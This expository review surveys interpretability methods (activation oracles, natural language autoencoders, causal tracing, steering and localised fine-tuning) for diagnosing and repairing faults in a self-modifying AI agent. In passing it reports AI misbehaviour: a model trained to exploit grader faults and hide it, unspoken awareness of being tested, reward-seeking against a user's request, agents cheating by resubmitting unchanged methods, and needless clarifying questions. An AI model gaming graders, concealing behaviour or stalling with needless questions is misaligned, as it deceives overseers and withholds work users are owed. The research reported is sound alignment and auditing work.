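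The Anthropic team that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds also asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When the team replaced that feature with a "California" feature, the model answered "Sacramento". This test could have disproved the explanation that the model used "Texas" to reach "Austin", so Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use the method as their standard for other tools. They also note that it takes a lot of human work for each prompt.

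### Asking a copy of the model

An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads. It takes in a question in ordinary language together with activations recorded from the original model, and it writes an answer. The question comes with some placeholder words. At each placeholder, the software scales a recorded activation $v$ to the length of the oracle's own activation $h$ and adds it:

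$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

This is much like concept injection, except that the copy has had training in describing what it receives.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained their oracle on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions the original model was following, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others were tasks of predicting up to 20 tokens just before or after the recorded activations. They then tested the oracle on fine-tuned models, which it had never seen in training. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that read activations. In another, Llama-3.3-70B followed coded instructions that it would not reveal, and the oracle identified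 them 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

Across four such tasks, the oracles matched or beat every earlier tool that used the model's internal states, but a text-only method did better on one of them. The strongest text-only method on the secret-keeping tasks was to begin a user message with words like "The secret is..." and have the model complete it. So an agent should probably try behavioural tests that take little effort before reading activations.

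### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

To use an oracle, someone has to know what to ask. A natural language autoencoder takes in only the activation. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, describes the activation in a few short paragraphs. A second copy, the reconstructor, which stops at the layer the activation came from, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained the two together to reduce the error between the original activation $h$ and the rebuilt one $\hat h$. They measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

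$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect rebuilding, and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, accurate rebuilding has to stand in for an accurate description.

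The verbalizer first learned to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. This usually gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models. A penalty for straying from the summaries' style kept the descriptions readable.

The tool helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes replied in Russian to a message entirely in English. In one case, the tool's descriptions referred to Russian before the message reached the word "vodka", which a reader might have blamed for the reply. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". They suspected the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. A self-repairing agent needs this kind of diagnosis, because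 it led to a cause that someone could remove.

Other descriptions included things that the model left out of its replies. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random points in each reply and checked whether any suggested that the model thought it was being tested. This happened in more than 5% of replies on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. It also happened in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. But in an evaluation that tempted the model to blackmail someone, the model's own words revealed suspicion more often than the descriptions did, perhaps because 50 points are a small sample of a very long reply.

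Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to an auditing agent, which had to work out what was wrong with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier researchers had trained this model to exploit known faults in the program that scored its answers, and to hide this. With the tool, the agent could find this root cause without access to the training data, which it could not reliably do with sparse autoencoders. The tool gave little help in listing the model's individual bad habits. Its descriptions of a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the faulty scoring program, while those of a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits.

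### Plausible answers

A reader that writes fluent sentences can confabulate as easily as the model it reads. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found that the public oracles for Qwen3 were often too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently invented details when pressed to be specific. Many apparent successes came from what the team calls text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the text near an activation and paraphrases it, as anyone who had read the conversation could. Oracles can do this because they spend most of their training predicting the words around an activation. An oracle is also a capable model that can sometimes work out the answer itself.

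*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) showed that earlier tools for putting a model's activations into words could do well on the usual tests without any access to those activations. Their descriptions often reflected what the describing model knew rather than what the other model represented. Nisbett and Wilson made much the same objection to people's reports about themselves.

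The secret-word test mostly avoids this objection because the word isn't in the text. Training can help too. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) chose training questions that an oracle couldn't answer by recovering nearby words, and report modest reductions in both vague and invented answers.

Natural language autoencoders also produce false claims. Their descriptions often mentioned names or quotations that weren't in the text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same while the rebuilding improved. Claims were true more often when they were about a text's general theme rather than its details, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and check any conclusion by another method. But they measured these error rates on claims about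 the text, which anyone can check. The error rate for claims about what the model was doing with the text may be higher or lower.

### Whether an oracle knows when it is right

An agent could tolerate many wrong readings if it knew which ones to ignore. To find out whether it could know this, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, tested four oracles on 20 secret words, with 6,000 questions for each oracle and method. They compared several ways of measuring confidence. One was to ask the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another was to ask the same question 20 times and count how often the most common answer came up. A third was to limit the oracle to the 20 candidate words, have it score each one, and use the highest score.

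The last three columns show how well each measure separates right answers from wrong ones. A value of 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect.

| Model read | Right in free text | Right when choosing from 20 words | Confidence the oracle states | Agreement among 20 answers | Score of the chosen word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
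| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

An oracle's stated confidence is not a useful guide to whether its answer is right. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B gave 100 almost every time, and the oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was on average more confident when it was wrong. An oracle's probabilities are much more informative than its stated confidence. When it has to choose from the list, the highest-scoring half of its answers are right at least nine times out of ten.

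Choosing from a list also made the oracles more accurate, because their wrong answers in free text were mostly generic words such as "secret" or "password". This suggests that an agent should list possible causes of a failure and have the tool score them. But the real cause may not be on the list, in which case a wrong one will score highest. Without a list, repeating the question is the better guide, though nobody has shown that this works as well for the causes of failures as for secret words.

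### A reader that learns to overlook something

Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on the particular model it will read can make it less accurate, though they had expected this to help. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. On models trained only to give hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret word named it 35% of the time.

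The oracle for "leaf" was still good at reading in general. When a model's hidden words were "leaf" and "moon", this oracle gave "moon" a high probability and "leaf" a low one, and the oracle for "moon" did the reverse. Probes could still find the missing word inside the oracle, and undoing the oracle's training in its middle layers made the word more likely to appear in the answer. The oracle evidently still contained the information but had learned to leave it out of its answers.

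The oracle probably learned to ignore the secret because it was in the background of all the training activations and was never needed to answer a question. If so, an oracle could miss a lasting fault in the same way. But the effect was much smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about their secret, and the experiment covers only one model and five words.

An agent that wants to check an edit should therefore keep a reader trained before the edit. This can work if the change is small. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used existing autoencoders on lightly fine-tuned versions of the four models they were built for. The autoencoders rebuilt activations noticeably worse only for the largest model. The researchers then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and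 had the verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions included the secret word for most of the models that had one. The fine-tuned model didn't have to write anything, and the most informative activations came from before the user's message. A reader like this could tell an agent what an edit had changed, including changes it hadn't thought to test for. The method was worse at detecting harmful training, where it beat an approach that used only the models' replies but didn't beat the best existing tools for comparing models.

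### Finding a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a reader's description could be a false explanation of an activation even if the activation can be rebuilt perfectly from it. In their example, an activation is described as occurring with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. Those words may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not change the score, even if the claim were false. The score depends on how well the description picks out the state, whether or not it is right about what the state does.

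Šekrst and Geld conclude from the autoencoder team's own results that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right subject, and that true claims are simply the closest. The team, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, which alone would suggest that the score tracks truth. But deleting a false claim on a related subject also worsened it more than deleting one on an unrelated subject. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment did not test any explanation of what the model was doing.

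Some descriptions of a model's activations have passed a causal test, which is the best reply to doubts about them. Claude Opus 4.6 normally completed a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. The rhyme changed accordingly about half the time. In another test, the instructions hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model in the same way, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

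Šekrst and Geld accept that these states affect what the model does, but deny that the tests show what kind of state each one is. The model might believe that even numbers earn a reward, or it might just be disposed to write them, and steering could have the same effect either way. They also argue that, where descriptions suggested the model knew it was being tested, a state that only registers artificial-looking prompts would fit the results too.

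This seems right, but how much it matters depends on the use. An agent that wants to stop giving even numbers needs to know which state to change, but may not need to know whether that state counts as a belief. The distinction matters more when the agent has to predict side effects. A belief about rewards would affect its behaviour in many other situations, while a leaning towards even numbers might affect very little else.

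### When the reader is a copy

Oracles and natural language autoencoders are hard to classify as either introspection or outside tools, because both are copies of the model they read. Similarity to the model being read seems to improve explanations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what internal features represent, how changes to activations would affect the output, and which parts of the input had influenced an answer. Models generally explained their own internals better than other models did, even when the other model was much more capable. The training treated the results of existing interpretability tools as correct answers, so a model trained this way may also learn those tools' mistakes.

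By the definition used so far, a copy that reads activations isn't introspecting, because an engineer with the same weights could build the same reader. A model trained to explain itself is harder to classify, because its advantage over other models looks like privileged access, but an engineer could run a copy and get the same explanations. The two cases then differ mostly in who has the weights.

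For an agent planning to change itself, it matters whether the tool that reads its internal states shares its mistakes. In the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, the verbalizer, which describes a model's activations in words, started as a copy of the suspect model. Its descriptions sometimes named the invented Oxford study from which the suspect model had learned about the scoring faults. The verbalizer's own training text never mentioned the study, so it presumably inherited this knowledge from the suspect model. This helped the auditors, but a copy could inherit a false belief in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may still be more honest than the original model, since its training rewards it for conveying everything in the activation. That would help reveal something the original model hides, but it would not correct a false belief that both models share.

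The model that reads activations can also be less closely related to the model that produced them. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a library of 26 million activations from Google's Gemma-2-9B, each stored with its surrounding text. To read a new activation, the agent finds similar ones, guesses what their texts have in common, subtracts that theme and searches again. When asked for the main concepts in summaries of legislation and short Wikipedia passages, it covered 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as an activation oracle and a sparse autoencoder did. The comparison used activations averaged over whole passages, which may have put the oracle at a disadvantage because it was trained on activations from individual tokens.

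The agent's mistakes come largely from gaps in its library. For example, it did badly on legislation until the researchers added some legal documents. These mistakes are less likely to match the mistakes of the model it interprets, and anyone can read the passages behind an answer. But the method finds only what similar activations have in common, so its explanations also need a causal test.

### What a tool has to show

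Before an agent trusts a reading over its own account, someone should change the state identified in the reading and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Šekrst and Geld suggest an easy first test for a natural language autoencoder, which is to edit the explanation in its description and rebuild the activation from the edited text. If the rebuilt activation stays the same, the reconstruction score is not evidence for that explanation. If it changes, the next step is to steer the model with the difference between the two rebuilt activations and compare the resulting behaviour with what the explanation implies.

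The tool also needs a known error rate on the kind of failure in question. An engineer could plant faults in a copy of the agent, as He did with the number-word rule, and count how often the tool finds them. With the harms assumed in the earlier break-even calculation, even a tool that was right 21% of the time, like the first oracle on secret words, would be accurate enough if a test caught nine in ten bad edits, but not without a test. This assumes that a correct reading leads to a good edit, which it may not.

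Finally, the tool's errors should be independent of the agent's. Suppose a failure has ten equally likely causes, and the agent and the tool each identify the right one half the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other nine causes, a diagnosis they agree on is right 90% of the time. If the tool always repeats the agent's mistakes, that figure falls to 50%, the same as for the agent alone. The planted faults can also test for independence. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about a quarter of the faults, so if both are wrong on nearly half, the tool mostly fails on the same faults as the agent.

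## From finding a cause to making the right change

Even when a tool reads an agent's internal state correctly and the reading passes a causal test, the agent still has to decide what to edit. In language models, editing the place where the tool found the cause often works no better than editing somewhere else.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

The first clear evidence came from attempts to rewrite single facts. ROME, an editing method from 2022, changes one matrix of weights so that a model gives a new answer, such as placing the Space Needle in another city. Its designers chose which layer to edit by causal tracing, which estimates where a model stores a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing helps with this choice, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a small older model, already got right.

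To trace a fact, researchers first make the model lose it. In one example, the model completed "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. After the researchers added random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle", this fell to 0.001. They then ran the noisy prompt again and restored the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

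$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If "Seattle" recovers to 0.462, the effect at those layers is 0.5. To measure how well an edit worked, the researchers used ROME to teach the model a false answer. They then calculated how much of the possible increase in that answer's probability the edit had achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

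They did this at nine layers. Facts with a larger tracing effect at a layer were not generally easier to rewrite there, as they should have been if a fact's location showed where to edit it. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

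ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods and other aims, such as erasing a fact. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained by the choice of layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, so a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They admit this is puzzling, because later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones. But tracing finds where information about the current answer is while the model processes a prompt, whereas an editor needs to know where a change would produce a different answer. Tracing was still useful for the broader choice of which word position to edit. It pointed to the last word of the subject ("Needle") as important,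 and ROME works better on average when it edits there.

### Hazards that a probe finds and the model misses

An agent repairing itself usually wants to correct a mistake rather than replace a fact. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct mistakes in medical triage. A model read a message about a patient and had to say whether it called for urgent action. Doctors had judged that 144 of the 400 messages contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction or a risk of suicide. Qwen 2.5 7B warned about 65 of these (45%). But a probe trained on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages almost perfectly, with a score of 0.982 (chance is 0.5).

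The team tried four ways of using internal states to correct the missed hazards. One used a different model, Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. The other three steered Qwen. One raised the sparse-autoencoder features most strongly associated with hazards. The last two added a vector pointing from Qwen's average activations on missed hazards to its average activations on detected ones, and differed mainly in how the team chose the layer.

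| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct warnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: changing hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: changing random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: raising hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: vector at layer 22, standard strength | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: vector at layer 22, 5 times as strong | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: vector at layer 23, standard strength | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
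| Qwen: vector at layer 23, 10 times as strong | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

At standard strength, neither vector corrected more cases than it made wrong. The best result, at ten times that strength, still left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. Steerling did no better with hazard concepts than with random ones, and oddly, the best setting for the hazard concepts was off.

Even the best result may overstate how well the steering works, because the team calculated the vector from the same cases it was meant to correct. The table also leaves out the 256 harmless messages, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the steering caused. On the other hand, the complete failure of the hazard features may be due more to that particular autoencoder than to the method. The team trained it on only these 400 messages, and about 9% of its features were active at a time, when almost none should be.

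It is also doubtful that Qwen "knew" about the hazards it missed. The team had scored its replies by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor", and a better search raised Qwen's measured detection rate from 45% to 73%. The probe scored 0.96 at the first layer, where the model has done very little with the text. The probe may also have learned to recognise where the messages came from. A doctor had written half of them, and 132 of those contained hazards, compared with 12 of the real messages that made up the other half. A classifier that could only tell the two halves apart would score about 0.83. So the activations contained information about the hazards, but Qwen may never have recognised them. An agent in that position would need to learn to recognise hazards, and pushing it to act on what it had recognised wouldn't help much.

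Basu and colleagues suggest leaving the model unchanged and using the probe separately to flag cases for a person to review. This would avoid the steering problem, but they haven't tested it.

### Changing a move in a maze

Steering might work better closer to the decision. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, navigate a small maze described in text. It had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it reasoned in writing before each move. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced a move, to follow how the model's preference developed. The preference typically settled about halfway through the reasoning.

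Predictions of how settled the model's choice was had a correlation of 0.77 with the true value when based on its activations over the last dozen or so tokens, compared with 0.64 when based on the length of its reasoning. But when the researchers added a vector associated with a particular move, the model made that move only 3.6% of the time, the same rate as with a random vector of the same size. Replacing the entire state over those tokens with one from another decision produced the intended move in at most 20.8% of cases.

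This is weaker evidence against steering than it seems. The activations showed how settled the choice was, which is different from which move the model would make. Also, no steering vector is known to work in this model, so the problem may be the steering technique.

Changing the written reasoning was far more effective. The researchers added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was the correct move. If the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the move in the sentence. Even at 0.95 or above, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases.

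But a sentence like that helps only an agent that already knows the right move. A more general instruction barely helped. When the researchers gave the model reasoning copied from a different position in the maze and told it to disregard that reasoning, it made the intended move in 1.0% of cases.

Correct beliefs didn't guarantee good moves either. Okcu and colleagues asked the model factual questions while it reasoned, such as whether there was a wall to its left. In 66 of the 161 cases where its preference changed from a good move to a worse one, it answered all six questions correctly before and after the change. An agent looking for a false belief to explain those changes would have found none among its answers.

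### A decision that steering could change

*Human Interventions as Labels* reports much better results with a simpler decision. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) gave models requests such as "ship the draft addressed to Sam" and a list of three items. The model should have acted if only one item fitted, and asked which one if several did. Five of the thirteen model families were suitable for the study because they often asked needless questions but sometimes acted correctly. Four of these five asked about 82% to 93% of the time when the request was clear.

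The researchers trained one probe to detect whether a request was ambiguous and another to detect whether the model was about to ask a question. They then shifted the model's activations along the second probe's direction. This turned 72% to 100% of the needless questions into actions, depending on the family, but only when they pushed the activations well beyond their typical value for acting. Moving them only to that value changed 12% to 20% of the questions in four of the families. The researchers tested random directions only at this milder setting, and those changed at most 1 of 74 questions.

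In four of the five families, the model asked needless questions even though its activations represented the request as clear. Changing what the model seemed to believe about the request had almost no effect in the two families tested. The models in those four families could already recognise a clear request, but anyone watching them would naturally conclude that they couldn't, and might train them to get better at it. Needless questions seemed to come from real uncertainty only in Phi-4.

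The researchers also used the two probes together to decide when to intervene, steering Qwen2.5-3B only if one probe indicated that the request was clear and the other that the model was about to ask a question. Failures fell by 74% to 83% in three runs, and the model lost only two to four of about 93 useful questions per run. Prompting the model not to ask unnecessary questions made matters worse in all three runs.

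With gemma-2-2b, a vector for a general habit of asking worked better than the vector for the decision itself, as long as the same two probes controlled when to apply it. Zavattari and colleagues conclude that choosing when to apply a vector matters more than finding the ideal one. This is the best evidence here that an agent could act on information it already has but doesn't use, although the tasks were tiny and the researchers knew the right answer to each one.

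### Localised training against ordinary training

The researchers also tried to make the repair permanent by fine-tuning each model on corrections of its needless questions, together with examples of its good behaviour. One version changed only the layers around the place where steering had worked, and the other used the same examples but changed all the layers.

To pass, an edit had to halve both the number of times an automated supervisor stepped in and a broader measure that also counted the time the supervisor spent watching. It could lose no more than 10 of about 100 useful questions and no more than 5 percentage points on a test of general ability.

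| Model | Training only the located layers | Training all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Passed 3 of 3 runs | Failed all 3, losing 11 to 14 useful questions |
| gemma-2-2b | Failed its only run, because it stopped asking altogether | Passed its only run |
| OLMo-3-7B | Failed all 3, losing 12 to 15 useful questions | Passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Failed all 3, losing 51 to 92 useful questions | Passed 2 of 3 |
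| Phi-4 | Passed 1 of 3 | Passed 3 of 3 |

The localised edit did clearly better in one family and worse in most of the others. Phi-4's result is closer than it looks in the table, because the localised edit removed at least 61% of Phi-4's failures in every run. Phi-4 had asked few needless questions to begin with, so the supervisor spent most of its effort watching, and that effort fell only slowly as the model improved.

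The experiments with gemma suggest that an edit confined to the right place may allow only a crude version of the repair. When the researchers trained three of gemma's 26 layers, it couldn't learn the corrections. When they trained 8 to 12, it learned to stop asking altogether. It didn't learn to limit this to clear requests until they trained 18. Qwen learned to make that distinction with 8 of its 36 layers.

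It would help to know in advance which models suit a localised edit. The team wrote down a rule for predicting this, based on how closely the vector for the decision resembled the vector for a general habit of asking. The rule failed on the first new model family. A revised rule, based on how deep in the network the decision was, failed later. The team decided not to look for a third rule because, with only five families, one could easily have fit the results by chance.

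They had nearly made a more basic mistake earlier. At first they meant to study a different failure, in which models asked a question, received the answer and asked again. This happened in 45% to 67% of cases. But the scaffolding hadn't shown the models their own earlier question, and once it did, the problem disappeared in both models tested, without any change to the weights. Later, training all of Qwen's layers to ask fewer questions brought the same behaviour back even though the model could now see its earlier question, so this time the cause was different and needed a different repair.

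### Predicting where training will act

The parts that produce a failure may not be the ones best able to learn its repair. If the agent needs a new skill, there may not even be anything to find yet. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, therefore try to predict which parts of a model will matter *after* fine-tuning. They train the model very briefly, on 1% of the examples and at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. They measure how this changes each part's effect on the answer, and then extrapolate:

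$$E_{\text{after}}\approx E_{\text{now}}+\tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(\theta)+S(\theta+K\Delta\theta)\big]\cdot K\Delta\theta$$

Here $E$ is the part's effect on the answer, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change the brief training made to them. $S$ is the rate at which $E$ changes as the weights change, and $K$ is how many times as far full training would move the weights in the same direction. Nobody knows the right $K$ beforehand, so the researchers average the results for ten values of $K$.

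They used these predictions to choose which fifth of Mistral-7B's weights to train on arithmetic. The trained model got 99% of the answers right, compared with 56% when they chose the weights by examining the original model and 44% when they chose them at random. On logic problems, using the predictions led to 99% accuracy, while examining the original model was no better than choosing at random (87% and 88%).

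Choosing individual weights by examining the model *after* the brief training, with no extrapolation, gave 87% on arithmetic. Choosing whole matrices the same way gave 99.6%, almost as good as the full method, though the full method did better on harder arithmetic. An agent may therefore learn more about where to edit itself from a small trial edit than from studying itself as it is.

These results probably overstate the advantage. Training all the weights in the usual way scored only 16% on arithmetic, less than training a random fifth of them, which suggests the settings didn't suit full training. Most of the answers were only one token long, so the method may not work for longer ones. Learning arithmetic also differs from stopping needless questions, where the behaviour to be changed already exists.

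### Repair guided by tests

A larger project used a less direct method, similar to the selection that improved the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes work at Anthropic in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair much smaller models. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and following instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, trained the model for about half an hour per attempt, and used the scores to decide what to try next.

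For each of three to five tests of the failure, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the training had closed:

$$c=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{original score}}$$

The researchers combined the values of $c$ by multiplying them and taking a root, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third gives a combined score of 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. An edit scored zero overall if it failed to improve the result on one of the tests. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

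For all ten failures, the highest-ranked method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they helped with almost every failure. The variety of tests mattered, because methods developed against just one test didn't generalise.

The agents could use any training intervention that followed the data rules, so some methods may have drawn on the models' internal states. But an agent didn't have to understand those states to succeed. Test scores, not readings of the model's activations, determined which methods survived. The result is therefore strong evidence for choosing repairs by testing, but we can learn little from it about whether internal readings would have improved the proposals.

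People had also done part of the diagnosis already, by naming each failure and building tests for it. A self-repairing agent with an unfamiliar fault wouldn't have this help. The agents also had to be watched. They cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and the researchers excluded those runs.

### Three uses for a reading

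An agent could use a reading to propose a cause, to choose where to edit, or to check an edit for side effects. The evidence is strongest for proposing a cause. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, descriptions of the model's activations led the auditors to the faulty training examples behind its unexpected replies in Russian. In the study of needless questions, probes and steering showed that most of the models already detected clear requests. In both cases, the reading changed what people would try to fix without having to identify which weights to change. A causal test could still rule out a wrong proposal before anyone edited the model.

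The case for using readings to choose where to edit is much weaker. The supporting evidence is that the localised edit reliably did better in one family, along with the predictions for short arithmetic and logic problems. The evidence against it is that ROME could rewrite almost anywhere, and that localised training failed in four families, either at least twice or in its only run. An agent that has to edit its weights should probably treat a located layer as one candidate and test it against ordinary training.

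Researchers have done the least work on using readings to check for side effects. The comparison of fine-tuned models by Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggests this could work. But in the experiments on needless questions, the researchers discovered the damage by counting how often the edited models failed to ask useful questions. None of the editing experiments here used a reading to reject a harmful edit. Readings could be most valuable where there are no behavioral tests like this, but their errors are also hardest to catch without such tests.

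Zavattari and colleagues recommend first trying repairs that are easy to make and undo. An agent would start by changing its scaffolding, then try a new instruction, then steering that applies only when a probe detects the fault, and change its weights only if those fail. It should test each step, because in their results the new instruction, one of the easiest repairs they tried, made the needless questions worse.
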